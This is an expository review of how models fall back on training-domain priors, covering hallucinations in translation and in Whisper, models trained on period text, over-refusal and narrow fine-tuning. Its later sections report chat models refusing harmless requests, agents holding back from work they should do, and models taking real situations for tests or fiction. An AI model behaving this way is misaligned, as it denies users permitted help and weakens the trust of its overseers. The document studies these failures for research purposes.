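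Researchers have also tried to measure directly how much each source token contributes to the output. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provoked hallucinations by corrupting the start of the translation and found that the translator then largely ignored its source. The measure is less dependable for translators built on large language models. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that a low source contribution predicts hallucinations in these translators only in some cases.

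### What a network falls back on

Müller and colleagues suggested that an unfamiliar sentence may produce an internal representation that the translator cannot use. Experiments on simpler networks offer a possible mechanism. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that assign labels or estimate numbers. They compared the outputs with the best constant answer, which is the one a network should give if it had to respond to every input in the same way:

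f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the training penalty. For a network that assigns labels, f* is usually the frequency of each label. Across eight datasets, mostly images but including product reviews, outputs moved closer to f* as the inputs became less like the training data.

Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to a fairly small set of patterns. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. When the team set the signal to zero near the end of a network, the biases alone produced something close to f*.

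There are exceptions. Images of digits that the team had altered to fool a network pushed its outputs further from the constant. The outputs of a network that estimated age from photographs moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but speckled noise raised its estimates, perhaps because the noise resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can still contain something that a network treats as strong evidence.

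The study did not test text generators, so applying it to translation is an analogy. For a translation system, the constant would be a probability distribution over text from the training domain, which could produce many different sentences. That fits the varied but medical output of the medical systems, though it fits "Sughum gravecorn" poorly.

The answer a network falls back on also depends on which answers were available in training. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues had a network either choose one of ten labels for an image or abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. Always choosing the same label would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice was to abstain. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier almost never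 did, because abstaining had never been the correct answer in its training.

Pretrained language models behave somewhat differently, because fine-tuning adds a new source of default answers. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. For the questions it could not already answer, the correct option was always B or C, in equal shares. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In a similar test with trivia questions, labelling the unfamiliar ones "I don't know" taught the model to give that answer mainly to unfamiliar questions. When the same number of these labels were assigned regardless of familiarity, the model gave the answer equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. The default came from the unfamiliar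 examples rather than from the average of the whole fine-tuning set.

### Google Translate's prophecies

In 2018 users found that Google Translate could turn nonsense into religious prophecy. Motherboard typed "dog" 19 times, set the source language to Maori, and got English text about the Doomsday Clock and signs that "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, produced references to the sons of Gershon, who appear in the Old Testament.

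Sean Colbath, a machine translation researcher at BBN Technologies, pointed out that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively few translated texts. The Bible exists in many languages, so it could have made up a large share of the training data for these three. Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, agreed that this could explain some of the outputs. A Google spokesperson called the outputs "simply a function of inputting nonsense into the system" and declined to say whether the training data included religious texts.

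The explanation is plausible, especially because Koehn and Knowles's Koran system did much the same thing with known training data, but it remains unconfirmed. Users shared the strangest outputs, so their examples don't show how often such outputs occurred. Accounts also differ on details. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, identifies the language of the "ag" example as Irish. The sentence about the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947, cannot have come directly from the Bible, though it could have come from modern religious writing.

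*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) shows more directly how training data can supply such text. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good German-English ones, and the kind of mismatch affected the kind of hallucination. In one version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German sentences, and the system translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a football player's comment on a victory. In another, they paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English translations, and the system produced rambling, repetitive text about the United States.

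### Thanks for watching

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder and a decoder, like an image captioner, but takes audio as input instead of a picture. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings, and it is still very widely used. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so invented text is easy to detect.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran the large-v3 version on 301,317 files of environmental sounds, artificial noise and silence. They had removed music and anything labelled as containing a human voice. Whisper still wrote words for 40.3% of the files. These were the most common outputs, along with one rarer but revealing one:

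| Invented text | Share of all invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.8% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.3% |
| "so" | 3.8% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.6% |
| "the" | 2.5% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.5% |

Amara is a platform for subtitling videos. The team concluded that training on video transcripts was a major cause of these phrases, which is hard to doubt in the case of a subtitling credit. The phrases probably appear over silence because credits and sign-offs are often on screen when nobody is speaking. If so, Whisper did more than fall back on common words, because its training data had linked silence to "thanks for watching", much as the mismatched pairs linked unrelated German sentences to the same English ones.

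The sound had some influence, as animal noises could produce "woof" or "bark". But the length of the recording often mattered more. In a test of 200 files, Whisper wrote text for 52% of them when they were cut or extended to 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. At any given length, fewer than a third of the invented transcripts matched what Whisper had written for the original file.

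*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study of recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these included harmful content, such as invented violence. Invented phrases were more common for speakers who paused longer.

One remedy is to keep silence from reaching Whisper. Barański and colleagues combined speech with other sounds, then used a separate program to remove everything except the speech before Whisper transcribed it. The share of transcripts with detected hallucinations fell from about 21% to 0.2%. Deleting common invented phrases from the transcripts also helped, but this can remove the same phrases when someone actually says them.

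### Teaching Whisper to write nothing

Zolkepli's paper, from September 2026, tries to repair the model itself. The obvious approach is to fine-tune it on recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Developers of a Malay version of Whisper had included such recordings in their training data. Their model wrote words for 17% of silent clips, compared with 62% for large-v3, but it recovered 41% of phrases that someone had really spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. It also transcribed none of the speech in 58% of clips with repeated words.

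The odds formula helps explain this. To transcribe well, a model needs to raise the odds of an empty transcript when the audio contains no speech and lower them when it does. If the model trains only on silent examples, it can reduce its training penalty without learning that difference, by making an empty transcript more likely for every recording, which is a change in the prior. The examples also teach the model to treat phrases such as "thank you for watching" as errors wherever they occur, because no example contains a person saying them. The vision-language model that learned to decline unsuitable pictures had a milder version of this problem, since it began to decline suitable ones as well.

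Zolkepli therefore added 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The same words were then correct for some recordings and wrong for others, so the model had to use the audio to decide. Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without the spoken phrases. Adding them reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

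The best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%. That test had only 42 clips, so 2.4% is a single clip. The larger tests give a fuller picture of this model and of its counterpart without the spoken phrases:

| Model | Words on recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | Word errors in English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 0.305 |
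| Fine-tuned without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 0.680 |
| Fine-tuned with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 0.398 |

This is one of the two pairs in which the spoken phrases increased the amount of invented text. The model without them invented less text, but it missed almost half of the phrases it should have transcribed. It also had the lower training penalty, as did nearly all the models without spoken phrases, because an empty transcript is easy to predict. A developer who chose the model with the lower penalty would therefore have picked the worse recogniser.

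The original model's 99.9% is partly a result of selection, since many of these recordings were included in the test because large-v3 had failed on them. The gain in recovered phrases may also be inflated, because both the training and the test phrases came from synthetic voices. The experiment also does not fully isolate the benefit of training on clips of the same phrases being spoken. Without those clips, 77% of the training examples had empty transcripts, but with them only 47% did, so adding the same amount of other speech might have had some of the same effect.

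The Malay model is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its training differed in other ways. In Zolkepli's experiments, silent examples without the spoken phrases reduced the recovery of real phrases, to between 51% and 60% in the models that kept their accuracy in English. But none of the 66 models left out repeated speech in more than 0.6% of clips, probably because their training data included examples of such speech.

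Invented transcripts can also be reduced without changing the model's weights. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared Whisper's activations on recordings without speech, some of which led it to invent text and some of which it correctly left blank. They then removed the part of the activations that best separated the two groups while Whisper was running. This cut the average rate of invented transcripts from 31.3% to 2.4%, but applying the change to every input also made Whisper reject real speech. In a validation test, large-v3 discarded 9.7% of spoken recordings. Applying the change only to recordings that Whisper already rated as possibly silent lowered that figure to 1.9%, though the average rate of invented transcripts rose to 3.7%.

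## Ambiguous words and requests read in the training domain's sense

The recordings that made Whisper invent text contained no speech, and many of the sentences that the medical translation models mistranslated were unlike anything in their training data. A model can also misinterpret an input that it processes well. Many words and requests have more than one reasonable meaning, and a model may choose the one most common in its training domain even when most people would choose another.

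### Word choice after fine-tuning on one subject

*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisits Koehn and Knowles's comparison of five training domains, using Llama 2, Meta's broadly pretrained language model. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on German-English sentence pairs from each domain, then gave every copy the same line of film dialogue, saying that the only way to help a woman is to examine the "Tatort", or crime scene.

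| Fine-tuned on | Translation |
|---|---|
| Law | "You can't help her, except by examining the scene of the crime." |
| Medicine | "You can't help her now, except by examining the scene of the accident." |
| Information technology (IT) | "You can't help her, except by examining the crime scene." |
| The Koran | "If you do not, you will not be able to help her." |
| Subtitles | "You can't help her, except to process the crime scene." |

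Only the medical copy translated the crime as an accident, and the paper notes that "accident" is common in medical text. The rest of the sentence is correct, whereas the older medical translators often turned such lines into unrelated statements about drugs. Broad pretraining seems to have limited the error to one word.

However, "Tatort" is not a clear case of ambiguity, because German has a different word for the scene of an accident. The error may have come from the English side, since "accident" probably follows "the scene of the" more often in medical text than elsewhere. Another test sentence contains a more ambiguous word, "Folienverpackung". It means a foil package, but "Folie" can mean a foil, a plastic sheet or a presentation slide. The IT copy translated the word as "slide pack", as one might expect after training on text about software. The subtitle copy produced "slide wraps",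 which is harder to explain by its training domain. The paper gives these translations as examples and does not count how often each kind of error occurred.

Its scores cover whole test sets. The copies did better than a conventional translation network both inside and outside their training domains, but they still did much worse outside those domains than inside. The copy fine-tuned on law scored 62.0 BLEU on legal text, about 3 points more than the conventional network. The copy fine-tuned on the Koran dropped by as much as 40 BLEU points on legal text. The drop was 14.4 points on COMET, which uses a pretrained model to compare meaning rather than wording.

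Some of that loss comes from differences in wording rather than misreading. The medical copy translated a heading from the IT test as "Prediction method", where the human translator had written "Method to calculate forecast". BLEU penalises the difference heavily, although the two mean almost the same thing.

A larger model reduced the problem but did not remove it. The copies described so far had 7 billion parameters. At that size, one trained on all five domains scored 1.7 BLEU below the Koran specialist on the Koran. With 13 billion parameters, the all-domain version was only 0.3 points behind on the Koran and beat the specialists in every other domain.

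*Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026) still lists domain mismatch among the unsolved problems of translation. The thesis follows the usual practice of defining a domain by the source of its texts, because a label like "medical" covers everything from clinical reports to public health advice. A model fine-tuned on drug leaflets may therefore learn the conventions of leaflets more than those of medical writing in general.

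### Models trained only on old text

A training domain can also be a historical period. Several teams have trained language models from scratch on text from before a cut-off year. These models are an unusual test of interpretation because many modern words were missing from their training data or meant something else.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. It also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models that a group of economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with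 data cut-offs between 1913 and 1946.

Keeping later text out is difficult. Old books exist on paper, so software has to convert scanned pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of standard conversion software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software is more accurate, but it inserted modern facts into the text.

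Wrong dates are another source of leaks. Library catalogues often date a journal by the year of its first issue, which let later volumes into TypewriterLM's training data. The model could give the date Czechoslovakia became a republic, which was five years after the model's supposed cut-off. An early version of talkie described Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) initially dated Chinese books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained twentieth-century text but almost nothing from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644.

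Fine-tuning such a model for conversation can also make it more modern, because the usual examples come from present-day people or chat models. Levine and colleagues took their examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers during further training, which they acknowledge modernised its behaviour. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if all its words came from a single old source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

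### Old answers to modern questions

Asked about the world in 2026, talkie described a Europe of a billion people, criss-crossed by iron railways, with steamships linking London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A ten-day crossing was out of date even for 1930, since liners had been taking about a week since the 1880s. TypewriterLM, which has a cut-off of 1913 but was trained mostly on text from between 1800 and 1900, defined a coach as a vehicle "drawn by two horses". A model's prior reflects all of its training data, so its answers may fit the middle of the period the data covers better than the final year.

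Talkie also predicted that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though its answer included a warning about tensions in Europe and Asia. Many people in 1930 made the same forecast. The model interpreted the question correctly but made a wrong prediction, so this example provides little evidence about how models interpret ambiguous inputs.

Single words are more revealing. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on British and some American texts from 1800 to 1875, then had it continue text about three modern inventions:

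| Word | Part of TimeCapsule's continuation |
|---|---|
| Airplane | "quite useless in open air" |
| Computer | "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus" |
| Internet | "the sea, and the sea is its great enemy" |

Grigorian and Yaghoobian offer a historical explanation for the diseased lung, in which "computer" suggested calculation, calculation suggested the mortality statistics of the time, and those suggested illness. This is possible, but they did not test it, and one can link almost any two words this way after the fact. Someone in 1875 would more likely have understood "computer" to mean a person who does calculations.

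The model's general weakness is a simpler explanation. Luo and colleagues asked several period models about events from before their cut-offs. TimeCapsule answered none of 394 questions fully correctly, while talkie answered 34.5% of its own set correctly and TypewriterLM 6.2%. A strange continuation about computers means little if the model's continuations about Victorian life are also strange. Grigorian and Yaghoobian could have checked this by adding ordinary Victorian objects and made-up words to the list.

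Chinese models provide clearer examples, because the characters in a new word often have older meanings. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese, the written language of China until the early twentieth century. The modern word for Bitcoin ends in a character that once referred to ceremonial gifts as well as money. When asked what Bitcoin was, the model described the jade that feudal lords presented at court. The word for the internet ends in the character for "net". The model began its answer with a character that combines with "net" to form an old word for a fishing net, then moved on to official instructions about manufacturing.

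The input still influences these answers. The model appears to use the familiar part of an unfamiliar word as evidence and to fill in the rest from the kind of text where that part usually occurred in training.

Liu's second model, Lüshi-1840, was trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. When given "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century term for a train, it wrote that the carriage was "so named because it has the force of fire". Liu's first model, whose training data included later text, wrote that it was "what is now called a train". Liu chose these examples for illustration, and the two models also differed in other ways. Still, Lüshi-1840's answer is a sensible guess from the parts of the term, and it would be hard to improve on without training data about trains.

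### Missing knowledge or a preferred meaning

A model may give an old-fashioned reading because the modern meaning never occurred in its training data, or because it occurred but the model still favours another. In the first case, the odds formula gives the modern meaning prior odds of zero, and the odds stay at zero whatever the evidence. If the meaning was only rare, a helpful context can still make it the most likely one.

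Real models are less rigid than this, because a prompt can supply the missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some short example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. The models then solved a few very simple problems, though far fewer than models trained on web text. In one solution, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

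Checking whether the training text contained the meaning in question is a direct way to distinguish the two problems. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM to define nine words whose use changed during the Industrial Revolution. It gave industrial meanings for four of them, though these were sometimes oddly narrow, as when it defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive". It gave older meanings for the other five. For example, it defined "matches" as the act of matching, although phosphorus matches had been on sale since the 1830s and must have been common in its training text. Missing knowledge is therefore an unlikely explanation.

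The definition format may partly explain the result. Three of the nine definitions contain "the act of", which suggests that the model was imitating dictionary entries. Luo and colleagues asked about each word in only one way and call the exercise preliminary. A request to light a lamp with matches would have better tested whether the model could use the common meaning.

Another approach is to measure how unexpected the input is to the model. The standard measure is perplexity:

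perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. An input with a familiar old meaning should have low perplexity, and an input about something absent from the training data should have higher perplexity.

Two of Chen and colleagues' questions fit this pattern. The modern Chinese word for outer space once also meant the sky or the void. A question about outer space had a perplexity of 29.5, close to the 31.3 average for prompts about real historical events, and the model replied with traditional cosmology. A question about artificial intelligence in the same format had a perplexity of 65, and the model described Buddhist ideas of wisdom and karma. So the model had probably applied a known meaning to "space" and improvised one for "artificial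 intelligence".

This is only an illustration, since there was one question of each kind. Perplexity also depends heavily on format, so it can be compared only between prompts of similar form. The bare question "What is Bitcoin?" had a perplexity above 4,000, partly because it lacked the opening that traditionally introduces a question and its answer.

Chen and colleagues' main experiment was much larger, with 92 historical prompts of each kind:

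| Prompt | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Real event | 31.3 |
| Invented event | 74.7 |
| Real event with an impossible detail added | 132.8 |

In one of the prompts with an impossible detail, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did in 1057, and then presents the emperor with the art of flying. The model's probabilities reflected that something was unusual, but it wrote, without noting anything odd, that the emperor read the work and approved.

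The model sometimes used phrases such as "I do not know", but more often for familiar questions (8.3%) than for unfamiliar ones (3.5%). This difference comes from successive versions of one model and could be due to chance. In Classical Chinese, an official might call himself ignorant out of politeness before giving a detailed answer, so the model had learned a polite convention. None of the seven English and Japanese models that Chen and colleagues tested expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions either. These models were older and fairly small, and had not been trained as assistants. Current chat models express doubt because developers train them to.

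Liu used a related measure to check Lüshi-1840's cut-off. Some passages are harder for every model to predict, so Liu divided Lüshi-1840's average surprise at each passage by that of a modern model. The result was 1.38 times as high for descriptions of events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four modern general-purpose models, the result was about the same in both periods. In a separate test with smaller models, adding later court records to the training data lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The models trained with and without these records began to differ at the 1820s, where the added records start.

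That experiment deliberately changed the training data, so it is good evidence that the measure detects missing coverage. It does not show which meaning a model will choose for an ambiguous word. It also does not rule out smaller leaks, since Liu found later material in the books that none of the tests on the model had detected.

To measure how much missing knowledge matters overall, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web pages. The modern model did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the difference roughly in half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

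The cause of the other half of the difference is uncertain. Levine and colleagues suspect poorly converted scans and a different mix of subjects. More generally, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a period model only in its training cut-off. Comparing a period model with one trained on web pages also means comparing books with web pages.

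### Modern models and old text

The same bias works in reverse when models trained mainly on recent text are asked about the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past, and some of its questions require a model to give the authentic period answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Models trained mainly on recent text can do worse than random guessing on these questions, because the answers are long enough for style to affect their probability, and modern wording may seem more likely. Fine-tuning one such model, Qwen2.5 7B, on period text significantly improved its results.

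Luo and colleagues separated style from subject matter using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. They removed questions that depended on modern topics, leaving subjects like cooking and fishing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of the remaining questions in the style of around 1800, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

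| Model | Original questions | Timeless topics | Timeless topics in old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (modern text) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM (text up to 1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (text up to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Removing modern topics made little difference. Changing the style lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of the two models with the earliest cut-offs. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder or introduced mistakes, all the models should have done worse. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant, perhaps because English from the 1920s is closer to the original wording.

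The modern models in the table are small or old, and newer ones adapt much better to a requested period. *Chronologic* also measured how far answers were from the intended date. The error was 105 years for Qwen2.5 7B, 15 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 13 for talkie's chat version. Yakura and colleagues caution that telling a modern model to answer from an earlier date does not reliably remove its later knowledge. An answer can therefore be written in a convincing old style and still rely on modern assumptions about the facts.

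### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

In computing, "killing" a process means stopping a running program. A chat model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process has treated a routine technical question like a request for help with violence. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, often by fine-tuning them on examples of such requests paired with refusals. If "kill" appears in those examples only in its violent sense, the training domain favours that sense.

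XSTest measures this effect with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the two groups form contrasts, in which a harmless prompt contains an alarming word and a similar harmful prompt asks for something dangerous. A model that reacts to individual words will treat both alike.

To test whether safety examples cause false refusals, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added different numbers of these examples to the fine-tuning data of Llama models. The more they added, the more often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts. This is stronger evidence than refusals by a finished chat model, which could have many causes. Whisper likewise missed more real speech when Zolkepli fine-tuned it on silent recordings without the matching spoken phrases.

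Safety examples in the training data might increase refusals by making the model more likely to refuse every request, which would be a change in the prior, or by teaching it that certain words are strong evidence of harm. XSTest alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because its harmless prompts were designed to sound alarming. If the model also began to refuse ordinary questions, such as ones about gardening, a change in the prior would be the more likely cause.

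A refusal does not prove that the model misinterpreted the word. The model might correctly interpret "kill a process" as a question about computers and still refuse because the request resembles training examples that ended in refusal. Asking the model to paraphrase the request before answering would show whether it misinterpreted the phrase or refused despite interpreting it correctly.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

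The refusal rate depends on the model, the requests and what counts as a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on harmful requests that all received a fixed refusal. Immediately afterwards, the model refused 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 76.0% of the harmful ones.

Both numbers matter. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts, and one that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless ones. Youden's J combines the two:

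J = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is 1 for a model that always makes the right choice and 0 for a model that refuses both groups equally often. For the fine-tuned model above, it is 0.760 − 0.092, or about 0.67.

*RefusalBench* (2026) used this measure to compare leading models of early 2026 on questions about biological research. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J was close to zero, so it was hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous question than a safe one. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a model has become generally reluctant to answer questions in a subject area without learning which ones are harmful.

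The method of counting refusals can change the result as much as the choice of model. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) applied two methods to the same answers that LLaDA, a language model, gave to XSTest's harmful prompts. A search for typical opening phrases of a refusal counted 53.5% of the answers as refusals, while WildGuard, a model trained to judge such exchanges, counted 97.5%. For another model, Dream, the figures were 69.5% and 91.5%. A phrase search misses refusals without a standard opening, such as a polite explanation followed by a change of subject, so studies that use one may also understate false refusals.

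Models increasingly act as agents, carrying out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. For an agent, the equivalent error is to hold back when it should proceed. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested for this error in August with 106 work situations and 30 combinations of model and settings. The agents held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of those where they should have held back.

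These agents clearly leaned towards caution. But 51 of the situations were designed around excessive caution and only 25 around excessive boldness, so the test may have made excessive caution more likely. The 28.1% doesn't show how often agents hold back in ordinary work, where fewer situations are close calls. Because the test did not vary the models' training, it cannot separate the effect of safety examples from the effects of instructions or other causes. Caution may also be reasonable when a wrong action would do more damage than a delay.

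### Ordinary situations taken for tests or fiction

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe chat models that treated real situations as artificial. Some models wrote during ordinary work that they were probably being tested, and others dismissed real recent news as fiction. These reports are mostly anecdotal and give little indication of how common the behaviour is.

The mistakes about news resemble those of the period models because a chat model's training data also end at some date, and a later event can look as improbable as an invented one. Missing knowledge is then enough to explain the mistakes, and the remedy is to give the model the current date and a reliable source.

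A model's suspicion that it is being tested could come from its training domain. Developers train agents on large numbers of artificial tasks, with imaginary companies and an automatic check at the end. If most situations of a certain kind were artificial in training, a model may overestimate the chance that a similar situation is artificial when a real user presents it. The anecdotes fit this explanation but only weakly support it, because they do not compare models with different training.

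The model may instead be responding to real cues. Tests often contain placeholder names, implausible coincidences or an obvious temptation to break a rule, and someone who noticed these would be right to suspect a test. But real work can contain them too, as when a programmer tries out new software with made-up customer records.

Two comparisons could separate the explanations. If removing the odd details from a prompt ends the suspicion, the model was responding to those cues. A developer could also give the same real conversations to versions of a model saved before and after training on artificial tasks. More false alarms from the later version would point to the training.

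## The constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves inside a model

Researchers have found that narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even when the model reads text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They found this by comparing fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning. A small calculation suggests why narrow training would produce this change.

### A model with two adjustable numbers

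Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, w and b, and brings up a theme such as medicine with this probability:

P(theme) = σ(w·c + b)

Here c is 1 if the input belongs to the training domain and 0 otherwise. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log odds into a probability. So b is the log odds of the theme on unrelated inputs, and w is the amount added to b when the input belongs to the training domain. Before fine-tuning, w is 0 and b is −4, which gives the theme a probability of 1.8% on every input.

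Every fine-tuning example comes from the domain and contains the theme, so the penalty is −log P(theme). These gradients show how the penalty changes with each number:

gradient for w = −(1 − P)·c

gradient for b = −(1 − P)

Because c is 1 in every example, the gradients for w and b are equal, and each training step raises both by the same amount. For the theme to reach a probability of 98% inside the domain, w + b has to rise from −4 to 4, so each rises by 4, leaving w at 4 and b at 0. On unrelated inputs, where only b counts, the theme now has a probability of 50%, although the training data contained no such inputs.

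Setting w to 8 and leaving b at −4 would fit the training data just as well without affecting unrelated inputs. But the data don't favor that solution, because they include no examples where c is 0.

Training on unrelated examples lowers b. In these examples c is 0 and the theme is absent, so the gradient for w is zero and only lowering b can reduce the penalty. With one unrelated example for every example from the domain, the theme's probability on unrelated inputs rises to about 17%, then falls to about 3% by the time its probability inside the domain reaches 98%. With one unrelated example for every ten from the domain, the probability on unrelated inputs ends at about 27%.

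The even split between w and b comes from the arbitrary choice to represent the domain by c = 1. If the model's internal signal for the domain were three times as strong (c = 3), most of the learning would go into w, and training on the domain alone would raise the theme to only 4% on unrelated inputs. If the signal were a third as strong (c = 1/3), the figure would be 96%. The calculation therefore explains why a shift might occur but cannot predict its size.

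It also leaves out much about real networks, including that they have billions of weights, that inputs can resemble the training domain to varying degrees, and that activations can change without visibly changing the network's answers.

### Every task answered in the same format

Early evidence for this kind of spread concerned the format of answers. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Google, to write "True" if one sentence followed from another and "False" if it did not. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's replies to trivia questions were "True" or "False", even though each question was preceded by a worked example with an ordinary answer. After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its replies to translation requests. The model also wrote "True" when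 asked to summarise a report on a Formula One race.

The team called this format specialization. It resembles the case of the vision-language model that described an airplane as "8" after training on digits, but this experiment also shows that the change happens early in training. The researchers shuffled the labels in a copy of the training data, so that the answers kept their format but were unrelated to the sentences, and compared the gradients from the two versions. At the start of training, the gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

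The model thus learned which answers were possible before it learned how to choose between them. The calculation above suggests this happened because every example pushes the model towards the true-or-false format, while the pushes towards a particular answer depend on the sentences and partly cancel out.

To fix this, they used a removable component to learn the format. They first froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable numbers placed before the input. They then trained the model itself with the soft prompt in place, and removed the soft prompt for tasks with other formats. A model trained this way correctly summarised the race report in a sentence and lost much less of its ability on other tasks. In effect, the soft prompt had absorbed much of the rise in b.

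mT5 was not trained as an assistant, and one worked example is fairly weak evidence of what a user wants, so current chat models would probably resist such training for longer. They are not immune to the broader problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even good examples, about gender equality, privacy or physical safety, can teach a model behaviour that it then applies in contexts where it is wrong.

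### One direction for many inputs

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined whether fine-tuning changes a model's internal processing in the same way for every input, which outputs alone cannot show. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with an adapter, a small trainable component that adds numbers to the model's activations and leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter can add different numbers at every token.

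In one task, the model learned to always pick either the risky or the safe one of two options. The team recorded what the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along the same line, although their size could vary. The direction sometimes also had a recognizable meaning. For the model trained to pick the safe option, the words most closely associated with the direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

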